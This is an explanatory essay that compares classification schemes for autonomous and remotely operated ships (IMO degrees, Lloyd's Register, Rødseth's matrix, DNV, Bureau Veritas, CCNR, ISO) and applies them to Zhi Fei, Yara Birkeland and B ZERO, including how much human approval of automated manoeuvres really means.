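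Lloyd's Register's *Digital Ships Procedures*, the society's list in 2026, still includes a January 2019 procedure for assigning digital descriptive notes to "autonomous and remote access ships". The procedure's title combines autonomy and remote access as the 2017 revision did, so the procedure presumably keeps the accessibility levels. Lloyd's Register marks it as being updated and asks readers to get in touch for more information. An owner ordering a ship now would be wise to contact the society before putting an AL into the specification.

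The code for unmanned systems is in active use. In 2025 the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the British regulator, made Lloyd's Register the first body approved to certify unmanned craft under an annex to the agency's Workboat Code. In *What we offer*, Lloyd's Register generally recommends certification under both the Workboat Code and its own code, since much of the evidence is the same. Lloyd's Register first aimed its code at small craft, including naval ones, but considers it suitable for larger, more complex vessels as technology and regulation develop.

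Other writers have continued to cite the older scale. More than a year after the revision, the *Legal Briefing* (2019) from UK Club, a marine insurer, described Lloyd's Register's classification as six levels from AL1 to AL6. Rødseth and Wennersberg listed AL0 to AL6 in 2023, correctly, because they were citing the code for unmanned systems. The meaning of "AL4" in a paper therefore depends on which document it comes from, which can't be determined from the date alone. References to decision support or AL6 indicate the autonomy levels, while references to permission and override on board indicate the accessibility levels.

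## Why did later schemes separate automation from the location of the crew?

Lloyd's Register left the location of the people out of its autonomy levels, but three of the four "degrees of autonomy" that the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee endorsed in May 2018 state whether seafarers are on board. Researchers and classification societies have mostly used separate scales for automation and human presence instead.

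### Four degrees for a review of treaties

The degrees served the IMO's review of its treaties. IMO (2018) gives their first wording, which comes to this:

| Degree | Who controls the ship | Are seafarers on board? |
|---|---|---|
| One, automated processes and decision support | Seafarers on board, though some operations may be automated | Yes |
| Two, remotely controlled with seafarers | People at another location | Yes |
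| Three, remotely controlled without seafarers | People at another location | No |
| Four, fully autonomous | The ship's operating system, which can make decisions by itself | Not specified |

The IMO called this arrangement non-hierarchical and noted that a ship could operate at one or more degrees during a single voyage. MUNIN's bulk carrier, for example, would be at degree one while a team on board brought it into port. It would probably be at degree four while it crossed the ocean on its own, and at degree three whenever the shore team steered.

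It made sense for a review of treaties to consider the crew, because some rules depend on who is aboard. The committee asked a working group to try the review's method first on a few rules. One of them, in SOLAS, the IMO's main treaty on ship safety, requires every ship to have plans for recovering people from the water. Seafarers can carry out such a plan whoever is steering, but a ship without seafarers needs some other way to do it. Another rule concerns the information that the master must receive, and it depends on who is in command and where. If time allowed, the group was also to look at the rule on how much an officer must be able to see from the bridge. That view matters only if somebody is there to look out.

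The IMO finished the review in 2021. According to the IMO, its committee then suggested a new code, preferably one "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy". The 2026 code doesn't use the degrees, but Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) point out in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* that they are still widely used elsewhere.

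### Two questions in one list

Moving from degree two to degree three takes the seafarers off the ship but can leave all the software unchanged. Moving from degree three to degree four gives the decisions to the system but does not specify whether anyone is on board. A higher degree can therefore mean a change in who or what makes the decisions, or in where people are.

Counting the possible arrangements shows where the list falls short. The crew, people elsewhere or the system may be in control, and seafarers may or may not be on board. That makes

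$$3 \times 2 = 6$$

combinations, of which one is impossible because an absent crew cannot control the ship from on board. Five remain, and the IMO has four degrees for them. Degree four covers both an autonomous ship with a crew and one without. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a ship "without crew on board", which is a natural assumption but is not in the IMO's wording. A ship could be at degree four with a dozen engineers living on it, and they would all need lifeboats.

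Shared control is harder to place. Suppose an uncrewed ship avoids other vessels by itself, but an operator ashore steps in when the system alerts them. The ship fits degree three if the operator counts as controlling it, and degree four if the software does. *Learning to Swim* describes the B ZERO project, whose bridge needs no watch for eight hours. This raises the same difficulty with a crew on board. Seafarers are there to operate the ship, as at degree one, but the system would make the decisions during those eight hours, as at degree four.

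A paper by Rødseth in Lee and Rødseth's conference proceedings cites the IMO's list as an example of ambiguity in such schemes. ISO had already sent the IMO an alternative in August 2018, three months after the committee endorsed the degrees.

### Grading the bridge separately

Before the problem arose, the Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships had already published definitions that graded automation and the crewing of the bridge separately. Ørnulf Jan Rødseth and Håvard Nordahl of the research institute SINTEF Ocean wrote the definitions, which appeared in October 2017. Zhang and colleagues call the forum's four automation levels the first classification for ships, though Lloyd's Register had announced its own more than a year earlier.

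Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem, in *Characterization of autonomy in merchant ships*, took over the forum's three crewing levels:

- *Continuously manned.* Somebody is always available at the controls on the ship.
- *Periodically unmanned.* Qualified people are on board but may leave the controls for a time, for instance at night in calm weather with little traffic.
- *Fully unmanned.* Nobody on board is qualified to operate the controls, though there may be other people on the ship. This may apply to only part of the voyage.

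These levels apply to a control position rather than to the whole ship. Rødseth and his co-authors then combined them with five levels of autonomy and three arrangements ashore. There might be no shore centre, a centre that steers the ship, or a centre that watches it and intervenes when called. This gives

$$5 \times 3 \times 3 = 45$$

combinations, ten of which they marked as impossible. A ship that a person must steer, for instance, cannot have an empty bridge unless somebody ashore is steering. They considered other combinations possible but unlikely, because few owners would pay for very capable automation and then keep the bridge fully staffed. So automation and crewing are separate properties, but a designer can't choose them entirely independently.

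Later in 2018 Rødseth went further and gave the ship and the shore a code each. In his paper in Lee and Rødseth, L stands for people on the ship ("local") and R for people elsewhere ("remote"). The number after each letter runs from 0 to 3: nobody, a backup who has to be called, somebody available at the controls, and somebody actively in control. A star marks the position in charge. DA, followed by a number from 0 to 4, is the degree of automation. Four of his examples show how the codes work:

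| Code | Automation | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| L3*R0 | DA0 | An ordinary bridge today |
| L0R3* | DA0 or DA1 | Nobody on board, and a person ashore steers |
| L1*R0 | DA3 | The bridge is empty for periods, with crew on call |
| L0R2* | DA3 | Nobody on board, and a person ashore is available |

The last two ships have the same automation, and the first two can as well. The IMO's degrees put the ship with an ordinary bridge at degree one and the remotely steered ship at degree three only because their crews are in different places.

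The notation is precise but easy to get wrong. In his text, Rødseth codes an engine room that the bridge monitors as L1R3*, which puts the bridge in charge, but in his table he codes a periodically unmanned engine as L1*R2, which puts the engineer on call in charge. He may have meant two different arrangements, but a surveyor who found both codes in a ship's documents would have to ask.

### Autonomy within known limits

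Rødseth's five degrees of automation describe the extent to which an operator can leave the controls, regardless of what the operator does at them. At DA0 (operator controlled), a person must always be at the controls and aware of the situation. At DA1 (automatic), the system performs a set operation such as berthing or crossing a fjord, and the operator judges how long it is safe to be away. On a sheltered fjord in good weather, that might be several minutes.

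DA2 (partial autonomy) and DA3 (constrained autonomy) may have equally capable software. Under partial autonomy, nobody has defined the limits of the software's abilities, so the operator still has to judge when to watch. Under constrained autonomy, the designers set limits that the system can check, and the system alerts the operator early enough to take over. If the operator doesn't respond, the system moves the ship into a predefined fallback. At DA4 (full autonomy), the system handles everything within its intended operating conditions, and nobody ever needs to be at the controls.

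In the crossing, a partially autonomous ship might turn correctly for the second ship and then sail into a fleet of fishing boats that its software can't sort out. An officer would have to notice the fleet first. A constrained ship might have a rule to call the operator whenever there are more than five vessels within 6 miles. The avoidance software could be identical in both, but only the constrained ship would call for help with the fishing fleet. (The rule is invented, though Rødseth does suggest limits on the number and distance of other ships.)

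Rødseth matched these degrees to the ten-level scale, with DA0 at levels 1 to 4, DA1 and DA2 at level 5, and DA4 at levels 7 to 10, which leaves level 6 for constrained autonomy. The match is loose because at level 6 the computer announces each action and gives the human time to stop it, while a constrained ship can turn within its limits without announcing it.

He preferred constrained autonomy for several reasons. One operator ashore can look after more ships if the ships alert the operator when they need attention. Testing is also easier. There are too many combinations of weather, traffic and equipment faults to test, and some are so rare that nobody has met them, but designers can set the limits so that the rarest cases go to a person. Limits also help with software trained by deep learning, because nobody can state in advance where its abilities end. In their earlier paper, Rødseth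 and colleagues had also given a security reason. Someone who wanted to divert an uncrewed ship could stage false collision threats, and a limit on how far the ship may leave its track would bring in an operator before it had gone far.

Rødseth acknowledged that he and his team had not studied whether constrained autonomy helps operators, and that it was not yet clear how easily designers could find suitable limits. Traffic and visibility are fairly easy to measure, but it is much harder to write a limit that covers another ship being about to make a mistake.

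### A matrix of automation and human control

*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) reduced the scheme to four degrees of automation and four of human control. It removed partial autonomy as a separate step and used "partial" for any system that can manage for a while but cannot calculate for how long. The degree of human control depends on how quickly a person can take over, so a combination of the two is safe only if the system gives the person more warning time than they need to respond.

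They divided the workable combinations into four classes:

- *Operator exclusive.* The operator must be at the controls all the time.
- *Operator assisted.* The operator stays close by and judges how long to be away.
- *Autonomous control.* The operator may be away for a known period, because the system can call in time.
- *Full autonomy.* Nobody is at the controls, and the system can handle every event expected in that state.

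The table applies these definitions to all 16 combinations. The times are rough, as in the original, and some cells involve interpretation.

| Automation | Person at the controls | Person about a minute away | Person about 20 minutes away | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Operator exclusive | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Partial | Operator assisted | Operator assisted, briefly | Impossible | Impossible |
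| Constrained | More attention than necessary | Autonomous control | Autonomous control | Impossible |
| Full | Person not needed | Person not needed | Person not needed | Full autonomy |

"Impossible" here means that the automation can't do the missing person's work. A ship with low automation can operate while its crew sleeps, but not safely.

A ship can occupy different cells of the table during a voyage. Rødseth and his co-authors give the example of a ship whose bridge is empty on a calm night, with constrained automation and a person about 20 minutes away. In port, the same ship has low automation and somebody at the controls. B ZERO's eight-hour watch-free bridge would presumably belong in the same cell as the calm-night example. An uncrewed ship whose operator ashore can respond within a minute would be one cell to the left of that.

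The matrix therefore has no column for location. If people are available both on the ship and ashore, only the higher degree of human control counts. This continues a trend in Rødseth's work, which first graded the crew on board, then coded ship and shore separately, and finally measured only how soon somebody could respond. In 2018 Rødseth and colleagues treated automation and autonomy as regions of a continuum and saw little use in a sharp distinction, but by 2023 Rødseth and Wennersberg held that autonomy is either present or absent.

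Leaving out the crew's location would not have helped the IMO's reviewers, although it is reasonable for someone designing a control system. An officer asleep on board and an engineer asleep in a house near the port might both need 20 minutes to reach the controls, but only the officer could pull somebody out of the water.

### From the matrix back to usable levels

Sixteen cells are too many for everyday use, and Rødseth and colleagues suggested merging the four classes into two. Operator exclusive becomes part of operator assisted, as the case where the operator judges that it is never safe to leave. Full autonomy becomes part of autonomous control, with a very long time before the next call. They considered this convenient for the many ships that would have continuous supervision from shore. The two merged classes differ in whether the operator must decide when to pay attention or can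 rely on the system to call.

Whether people or automation should perform a task depends on the function and the conditions. One example is an autonomous ship sailing between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway, with ten legs and port operations each way. Many of these are alike, so all 20 can be grouped into six types of operation, such as sailing through sheltered water. Three functions (energy production, cargo handling and navigation) are then assigned to people or automation. Listing each function for each leg or port operation would take $20 \times 3 = 60$ entries, but only eight are needed. For instance, one entry for energy production covers the whole voyage, and navigation in port shares an entry with navigation in dense traffic.

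This works only if the entries leave no gaps and don't overlap. Let $O$ be the set of all conditions in which the ship may operate, and let $M_{jk}$ be the conditions covered by entry $k$ for function $j$. For every function,

$$\bigcup_k M_{jk} = O \quad\text{and}\quad M_{jk} \cap M_{jl} = \emptyset \ \text{ whenever } k \neq l.$$

A gap between arrangements would mean that nobody had the job of navigating in some conditions. If two arrangements applied at once, the operator and the system might each expect the other to act.

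If the owner wants to use the ship on a new route, and the existing approval already covers the waves, traffic and water depths there, the owner can in principle show this and avoid repeating most of the approval process. A single level of autonomy for the ship could not support that argument, because it doesn't include those conditions.

In *Levels of autonomy for ships* (2022), Rødseth converted the matrix back into a set of levels, which he considered more useful in practice. He based the levels on how the crew would likely be organised on land or on the ship, so location was again part of the scheme. Owners presumably think in those terms because they have to hire the crew and decide where they will work. A year later, Rødseth and Wennersberg proposed three "cooperation modes": operator exclusive, operator assisted and constrained autonomous. They left out full autonomy because they considered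 it unlikely for merchant ships.

### How DNV and Bureau Veritas divide the work

Classification societies reached similar solutions by grading functions. DNV GL, the Norwegian-German society now called DNV, described its own 2018 guideline and those of its competitors in a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency. The guideline has five levels, each of which applies to a function and not to a ship:

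| DNV level | What it means | Ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| M | A person operates the function manually | 1 |
| DS | The system supports the person's decision | 2–4 |
| DSE | The system can also act, once a person has acknowledged the action | 5 |
| SC | The system controls the function, and a person can override it | 6 or 7 |
| A | The system acts, normally with no possibility for a person to intervene in the function | 7–10 |

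The last column is an interpretation. The abbreviations DSE and SC are more reliable than the phrase "human in the loop", because the study's summary uses that phrase for both, although of the two, only a DSE system waits for a person.

DNV also divides each function into detection, analysis, planning and action, and lets a person, the system or both carry out each part. The four parts correspond to acquisition, analysis, decision and action. *Alder* and *Birch*, the two ships whose software waits for an officer to accept a turn, would both be at DSE for collision avoidance. But *Alder*'s specification would assign detection and analysis to people and the system together, while *Birch*'s would assign them to the system alone.

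For each part, people and machines together must perform at least as well as on a conventional ship. Taken literally, this would prevent a builder from using excellent planning software to make up for a poor lookout. The guideline encourages designers to state whether the operators are on board or elsewhere, but it has no scale for location. Rødseth and Wennersberg cite a 2021 edition that still has five levels for navigation functions, so a contract that uses the letters should also name the edition.

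Bureau Veritas does have a scale for location, or rather two. Its 2019 guidelines combine the automation categories A0 to A4 with direct control by people on board, from DC0 to DC3, and remote control, from RC0 to RC3. The control categories depend on whether people are actively monitoring the ship, are available to answer an alarm, and so on. This could in principle produce

$$5 \times 4 \times 4 = 80$$

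descriptions of a single system, and the description may change during a voyage.

Even here, the separation is incomplete. According to DNV GL, the person in category A0 is on board by definition, whereas from A1 upward the person may be on board or ashore. A1 also requires the system to analyse information and suggest actions. A tug steered from ashore using cameras and a radio link, with no software to analyse information, would therefore fit neither category. Removing the crew's location from the definition of A0 would allow the tug to fit there, and the DC and RC categories already cover location.

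Instead of using levels in its own work, the European study proposed recording which functions the designer wants to automate, how much of each stage the system performs, what people still do, how many there are and where they work. This description is longer than a code such as "A2, DC1, RC2", but readers can understand it without a key.

### Who handles the fallback?

Schemes modelled on the levels for road vehicles treat responsibility for the fallback as a main dividing line. The best-known example for vessels comes from the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine (CCNR), which regulates traffic on that river. CCNR's *International definition of levels of automation in inland navigation* (2022) has six levels:

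| CCNR level | Steers and sets the speed | Responds to surroundings | Handles the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Boatmaster | Boatmaster | Boatmaster |
| 1, steering assistance | Boatmaster, with automatic steering | Boatmaster | Boatmaster |
| 2, partial automation | System | Boatmaster | Boatmaster |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Boatmaster |
| 4, high automation | System, in certain contexts | System, in certain contexts | System |
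| 5, full automation | System | System | System |

The table simplifies levels 1 and 2, where the system uses some information about the surroundings. The automation at levels 1 to 3 is also limited to particular contexts, such as one stretch of river or the passage through a lock. The big change for the boatmaster, the person in charge of a river vessel, comes at level 3, where the system takes over collision avoidance. The boatmaster must still respond to the system's requests and to failures. At level 4 the system doesn't rely on anybody responding.

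The CCNR kept location out of these levels. In a footnote, it allows remote control at different levels, subject to conditions that the authorities may set. In another, it acknowledges that level 4 combines two abilities, operating normally without human help and dealing with every fallback, and that the level could be split in two. A vessel that operates normally without help but can't deal with a failed rudder doesn't qualify for level 4.

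Ships and cars differ in what counts as a fallback. In the road-vehicle scheme and on the Rhine, a person who takes over because the automation has reached its limit is handling the fallback. ISO's vocabulary for autonomous ships treats this handover as part of normal operation. Three of its definitions, from ISO, explain why:

- The *operational envelope* is the set of conditions and ways of working for which designers have built the ship system. It includes the division of work between people and automation, so it continues beyond what the automation can do alone.
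- A *tolerable event* is a technical or operational event, such as heavy weather, damage or an operator's mistake, for which the designers have planned a response that keeps the system within the envelope.
- A *fallback state* is a designed state that the ship can enter when it cannot stay within the envelope. Being in that state should not create an intolerable risk.

If *Birch* were uncrewed and called an operator ashore about a fishing fleet, the call would be a tolerable event. The ship would enter a fallback state only if nobody answered in time, or if the link failed with no planned alternative. Under the Rhine levels, the call itself would put a person in charge of the fallback. An owner required to report "every fallback" could therefore file hundreds of reports a year under the Rhine levels and almost none under the other definition.

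ISO's definition suits ships better, because owners expect to keep operators ashore and use them regularly. It also requires the designer to plan for an operator who doesn't respond. But it makes the envelope, and any approval based on it, depend on people as well as equipment. An owner who cut the onshore night shift could put the ship outside its envelope without changing any equipment.

ISO also names four ways an operator can control a ship. *Monitoring* means watching without influencing any necessary process. *Strategic control* means issuing instructions for a whole fleet, much like a master's standing orders. *Tactical control* means influencing the system's conclusion for a particular purpose, for example by increasing the distance at which the ship must pass others and letting the system work out the turn. *Direct control* means steering the ship. In the MUNIN example, the shore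 operator used tactical control when raising the permitted distance from the track, a case that didn't fit the ten-level scale.

An annex to the ISO vocabulary also links degrees of automation with degrees of human control, according to Rødseth and Wennersberg. The annex is informative, so nobody has to follow it to comply with the vocabulary.

### A matrix in a contract or a statute

The matrix is a more accurate description than a single label such as "degree three", but parties who write it into a contract have more to agree on. A specification based on the matrix might read, "Navigation on the open sea, with no more than five vessels within 6 miles: constrained automation, operator ready within 20 minutes. Navigation in port or in denser traffic: officer at the controls." The parties would still need entries for the engine, the cargo and bad weather. They would also have to agree on how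 the ship counts vessels, because after a collision each side would want to prove which entry applied at the time.

For a large ship, this extra work is probably worthwhile, since owners already have to do much of it. In 2021 Rødseth and colleagues compared guidelines from the Norwegian Maritime Authority and five classification societies. All required descriptions of the system, its intended operations and its surroundings, whatever the ship's level. All but Bureau Veritas's also required the geographical area. Only Lloyd's Register's code didn't cover how people and automation would share responsibility. A contract can refer to these documents instead of repeating them, and use a short label only as a heading.

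*A responsibility-centered approach to defining levels of automation* proposes defining autonomy by responsibility instead of by what the equipment can do. That is attractive in a contract, where the parties can decide between themselves who must act and who pays if nobody acts. It is less helpful in a statute, because a court can't use the level to find out who is responsible if the level itself depends on the answer.

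A statute is harder to write than a contract because it has to cover ships that nobody has designed yet. Legislators like thresholds, such as "ships at degree three or above must have a second data link". On a single list, it is clear which ships the rule covers, even if it also covers some that don't need the link. A fully autonomous ship with a crew on board would have to have one, though its crew could take over if the first link failed. A matrix puts automation and human presence on separate axes, so it has no single order for "or above" to refer to. Legislators would have to decide cell by cell which ships need the second link.

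They could avoid most of this by basing each rule only on the property that matters to it. A rule about data links could apply to any ship that depends on people ashore, and a rule about lifeboats to any ship with people on board. A rule about testing software could apply to any function that the system may perform without supervision. None of these rules requires a complete matrix or a level for the whole ship. However, an owner would have to check each rule to see whether it applies, instead of looking up a single number.

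## Where do the categories blur on real ships?

An owner who checks rules one at a time can state each fact about a ship separately. A single autonomy label has to combine those facts, and every scheme leaves some out. Classifying one system under every scheme, then changing one fact at a time, helps show which facts each scheme omits.

### One system in six schemes

In another version of the crossing, the cargo ship has nobody on board. The system detects the other vessel, chooses a 40-degree turn three minutes later and announces it to an operator ashore. The operator watches only this ship, can respond within a minute and has two minutes to object. If no objection arrives, the ship turns when the two vessels are 6 miles apart.

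The second column of the table grades this arrangement. Each column after that changes one fact and keeps the rest.

| Scheme | Operator ashore can object | Officer also on board | Operator must approve | Operator watches five ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-level scale (1978) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| SARUMS method | 3, delegated | 3, delegated | 2, directed | 3, delegated |
| MUNIN mode | Autonomous control | Autonomous control | No matching mode | Autonomous control |
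| Lloyd's Register autonomy level | AL4 | AL4 | AL3, probably | AL4 |
| Lloyd's Register accessibility level | AL5, presumably | AL4, presumably | AL5, presumably | AL5, presumably |
| IMO degree | Three or four | Two or four | Three | Three or four |
| Rødseth's 2018 code | DA3, L0R2* | DA3, L1R2* | DA1 or DA2, L0R2* | DA3, L0R2* |

Some of these entries are more certain than others. The IMO's list has no rule for whether an operator who can only object is controlling the ship, so degrees three and four both fit. MUNIN's mode fits loosely, because MUNIN's ship notified the operator of a turn but gave no countdown. DA3, constrained autonomy, requires defined limits, which the description of the crossing doesn't include. Without them, the same software with the same veto would be at DA2.

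If an officer is asleep on board while the operator ashore keeps the right to object, only the rows that depend on whether anyone is on board change. The IMO's degree three becomes two, Rødseth's L0 becomes L1, and the accessibility level drops if the officer could override the steering. The ship stays at SARUMS method 3, since SARUMS counts a vessel as unmanned if nobody on board controls its navigation. But if the officer got up and took over the right to object, the ship would drop to method 0, although the officer would be doing the same thing the operator had been doing.

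Requiring approval changes a different set of rows. The ship drops one step on the ten-level scale, in SARUMS and on Lloyd's Register's older scale. The IMO entry settles at degree three, because a person ashore now makes the decision. MUNIN has no mode in which the ship works out a turn and then waits for permission. Rødseth's entry is the least certain. He matched level 5 with DA1 and DA2, so the ship should move down from DA3. But a system that always calls a person in good time before turning also fits his description of constrained autonomy, with limits so tight that every encounter reaches them.

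Giving the operator four more ships changes nothing in the table. Suppose each of the other ships takes up three minutes of the operator's attention an hour. The operator is then busy elsewhere for

$$4 \times 3 = 12\ \text{minutes}$$

in every hour, so about one announcement in five arrives while the operator is dealing with another ship. Some of those would still get an answer in time, but the veto is clearly weaker than before. The 2021 matrix by Rødseth and his co-authors could register the difference if the operator's response time became longer than the system's warning. All the schemes in the table give the same label to a ship with its own supervisor and a ship with a fifth of one.

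### Zhi Fei in harbour and at sea

*Zhi Fei* is a Chinese electric ship, about 110 metres long, that carries up to 300 twenty-foot containers. It has sailed commercially between Qingdao and Dongjiakou, in Shandong Province, since April 2022. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Ship Completes First Autonomous Docking and Cargo Handling* (2026) describes the ship by three modes rather than by a level of autonomy. The crew can navigate, a shore station can steer by remote control, or the ship can navigate autonomously.

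With a crew on board, these modes correspond to the IMO's degrees one, two and four. The ship could use all three on its longest run, which is 89 nautical miles and takes almost seven and a half hours at its top speed of 12 knots. The available modes also depend on where the ship is, because remote control needs a 5G link. The operating company, Navigation Brilliance (BRINAV), had to work with three telecommunications companies to improve coverage.

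On 21 February 2026 *Zhi Fei* docked itself at Qingdao for the first time. Suction cups at the berth gripped the hull within 30 seconds, and automatic cranes and trucks then handled the cargo. CGTN (2026), China's state-run international broadcaster, presented this as the first "full-process unmanned operation" of a container vessel.

The port made part of that achievement possible, because at an ordinary berth the same ship with the same software would presumably have needed people to handle mooring lines. "Unmanned" is also ambiguous here. The Week's *Chinese container ship Zhi Fei completes world's first end-to-end autonomous operation* (2026) repeats a report that the ship arrived by "fully unmanned autonomous navigation" and BRINAV's claim that it has operated with 30 percent fewer crew than a conventional ship. Both may be true if "unmanned" means that nobody touched the controls, but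 under the ISO vocabulary a ship with anybody on board is not unmanned. Neither The Week nor The Maritime Executive reports who was on board that day.

BRINAV also counts more than a million independent decisions by the ship's systems over more than 48,000 nautical miles. That comes to

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{48{,}000} \approx 21$$

decisions per mile, or one every 14 seconds or so at 12 knots. If the ship was in autonomous mode for only part of the distance, they came even faster. Most of them must have been small corrections to course or speed, since no ship meets another vessel every 14 seconds. An autopilot that adjusts its rudder could run up a similar total. The figure therefore doesn't help a buyer who wants to know how many crossings the system has handled, or how often somebody stepped in.

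### Yara Birkeland, function by function

*Yara Birkeland* carries containers of fertiliser from a factory at Herøya, Norway, to the port of Brevik, 11 nautical miles away. It made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. In 2024, according to its owner, the fertiliser company Yara, the ship could leave the quay, cross to Brevik and dock by itself while a navigator on board watched. Three people were on board to supervise it.

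Other functions were much less automated. The crew still moored the ship by hand while engineers tested robotic arms for the job. Tests had not yet begun on the artificial-intelligence system meant to decide how the ship responds to other vessels, obstacles and changes in the weather. In an "autonomous crossing" at the time, then, the ship could follow its route and bring itself alongside, but the navigator presumably still had to notice a ferry ahead and decide what to do about it.

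The table sets out the position in 2024. The last column is an interpretation.

| Function | Who did the work | Ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the quay, following the route, docking | Ship, with a navigator watching | About 7 |
| Responding to other vessels | Navigator, presumably | 1–4 |
| Mooring | Crew, by hand | 1, in the 2000 wording |
| Dealing with electrical faults | Electrician on board, about to move ashore | 1 |

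The electrician's move would reduce the crew from three to two without changing any entry in the last column. The average of the four rows would be around 3, which describes none of the functions well.

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) avoids averaging across a whole ship by grading its functions separately. It defines functions as groups of tasks, duties and responsibilities needed to operate a vessel. In its guide, ABS warns against equating autonomous functions with unmanned operation. With separate grading, *Yara Birkeland* could have a certificate for automatic docking that didn't cover its lookout or mooring lines.

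Descriptions from the ship's technology supplier, Kongsberg, are harder to reconcile. According to Kongsberg's *First electric autonomous ship*, nobody has to be on board because the ship can navigate itself or be controlled remotely. Kongsberg's *The first electric autonomous ship ever* describes people on the bridge at all times, as the law requires, with the crew down from five to three and soon to be two. The first page describes what Kongsberg built the equipment to do, while the second describes an actual voyage. The second page also presents the robotic mooring arms as already working autonomously, but in Yara's account they were still on trial. To determine the ship's level of autonomy, a reader would need to know which page a claim came from and its date.

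Yara planned to finish a two-year trial of autonomous operation by the end of 2024 and then have the ship certified. In its 2024 account, it expected to be close to finishing by early 2026 and blamed the delay on slow technical development and the lack of regulations. *Marit*, an electric cargo ship belonging to the Norwegian food distributor Asko, has had a similar wait. It was designed to cross the Oslofjord without a crew. In July 2026, Krogness reported in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that, pending final approval, the ship had two people on board who could take control if necessary.

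These ships are also a real example of the table's last column. According to Kongsberg, one operator at the remote operations centre in Horten oversees three ships: *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and Asko's other ship, *Therese*. The centre sends out engineers and can take over the steering. While there are still people on all three bridges, someone is in charge of the other two ships when the operator is busy with one. That will no longer be true once the crews have gone, and few of the labels would show how many ships the operator oversees.

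### A watch-free bridge with a crew below

The German B0|BZERO project, which aimed for a bridge that needs no watch for eight hours, tried out its equipment on an existing ship, the *MOL Glide*. Hoppe Marine's *Article about the commissioning carried out for the B-Zero project* (2021) records the start-up of the sensors on board. The partners presented their results in Bremen in September 2023, after almost four years of work, according to *News 3.23* (2023), a newsletter from Fraunhofer CML, the research institute that led the project.

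Software takes the place of the officer of the watch. The preliminary design in *Learning to Swim* gives it 15 factors to monitor, from traffic to the ship's rolling, and each factor has a limit or will get one. Together they put the ship in one of three situations:

| Situation | Examples | What happens | Ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limits | Open sea, light traffic, good weather | The system navigates alone | 7 or higher |
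| Unclear | Visibility of 3 miles or less, a roll of 10 degrees or more, another ship about to pass too close | An officer comes to the bridge and decides who has control | 2 or 3, if the officer picks a manoeuvre from the system's list |
| Outside the limits | Wind of Beaufort force 8 or more, 50 metres of water or less under the keel, failure of the radar or steering | An officer must take over at once | 1 |

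The last column, again an interpretation, shows the ship dropping several levels in the few minutes it takes to run into fog. The system has less freedom in more difficult conditions. The depth limit alone would rule out much of the southern North Sea, so this is a design for deep water, whatever its level of autonomy there.

The B ZERO partners described the officer's role differently. On its project page, Fraunhofer CML describes a bridge that is unmanned for hours while the officers do other work. Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement's *Bernhard Schulte participates in the research and development project B ZERO* describes officers who "take on a monitoring role" and can also turn to other tasks. In Rødseth's code, an officer monitoring the ship would be L2, available at the controls, and an officer doing paperwork two decks down would be L1. The watchkeeping standards don't allow an empty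 bridge, so they would prohibit the second arrangement.

The IMO's degrees were too coarse for the project's researchers, who tried to calculate a level instead. *Learning to Swim* scores a ship from 1 to 5 on each of six scales: crewing, control mode, sea area, environment, traffic, and the ship's own limits. It plots the scores on the spokes of a spider chart, joins them up, and turns the area of the resulting shape into one of five levels. Scale the area so that a ship with the same score $r$ on every spoke gets $r^2$, which gives the paper's maximum of 25. The formula is then

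$$A = \frac{r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + r_3r_4 + r_4r_5 + r_5r_6 + r_6r_1}{6}.$$

A ship whose scores run 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 around the chart gets $62/6 \approx 10.3$, which is "high autonomy". If the spokes are reordered so that the same ship's scores run 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, it gets $30/6 = 5$, or "conditional autonomy". *Learning to Swim* concedes that the area hides the separate scores, and that middling scores throughout can produce the same level as a mixture of high and low ones. The dependence on spoke order seems a more serious fault, because it comes only from how the chart is drawn.

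### When approval may be a formality

The unclear situations in B0|BZERO include a version of the crossing. The system calls an officer if the ship has to give way and the other vessel's closest approach will be within 1.5 nautical miles and no more than 12 minutes away. On the bridge, the officer looks at the traffic and the manoeuvres the system offers, and can either pick one and leave the system in control or take over the watch.

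On paper this is decision support with a human firmly in charge. But consider the time. Twelve minutes before the ships meet, with the distance shrinking at 24 knots, they are 4.8 miles apart. The officer has

$$\frac{4.8 - 3}{24}\ \text{hours} = 4.5\ \text{minutes}$$

before the turn must begin. If it takes two minutes to reach the bridge, 2.5 minutes are left, and checking the other ship's bearing takes three. *Birch*'s officer, whose alarm came at 4 miles, was in exactly the same position.

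The officer is free to reject every manoeuvre on the screen, but has not had time to build up the picture of the traffic needed to find a better one, so picking from the list is much easier. An accident report would still record that the officer chose the manoeuvre. The system would be at level 2 or 3 on the ten-level scale, lower than *Birch*'s level 5, even though the officer's consent would be no more meaningful than on *Birch*.

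Calls to the officer should be rare. *Learning to Swim* notes that the software should act early enough to prevent such close approaches. A call would therefore often mean that something had already gone wrong, such as another ship turning unexpectedly. The design was also preliminary, and calling the officer at 20 minutes instead of 12 would relieve most of the pressure, though it would not change any label in the table.

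### Consent given before departure

In B0|BZERO, a person also decides during voyage planning which parts of the route are suitable for autonomous operation. Shallow water, dangerous areas, areas with a bad forecast, and areas where a shore station supervises the traffic are unsuitable. An officer must take over at least 12 minutes before the ship enters one of them.

Suppose that at eight in the morning the master marks a stretch of open sea as suitable for software navigation. At two in the afternoon another ship crosses the vessel's path there, and the software turns the vessel by itself. The master chose the stretch unaided, which is level 1 on the ten-level scale, but had no part in the turn, which is level 7 or above. A company would be wrong to treat the master's signature as approval of the turn and call the system level 5. The master agreed to let software navigate that stretch before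 anyone knew the other ship would be there.

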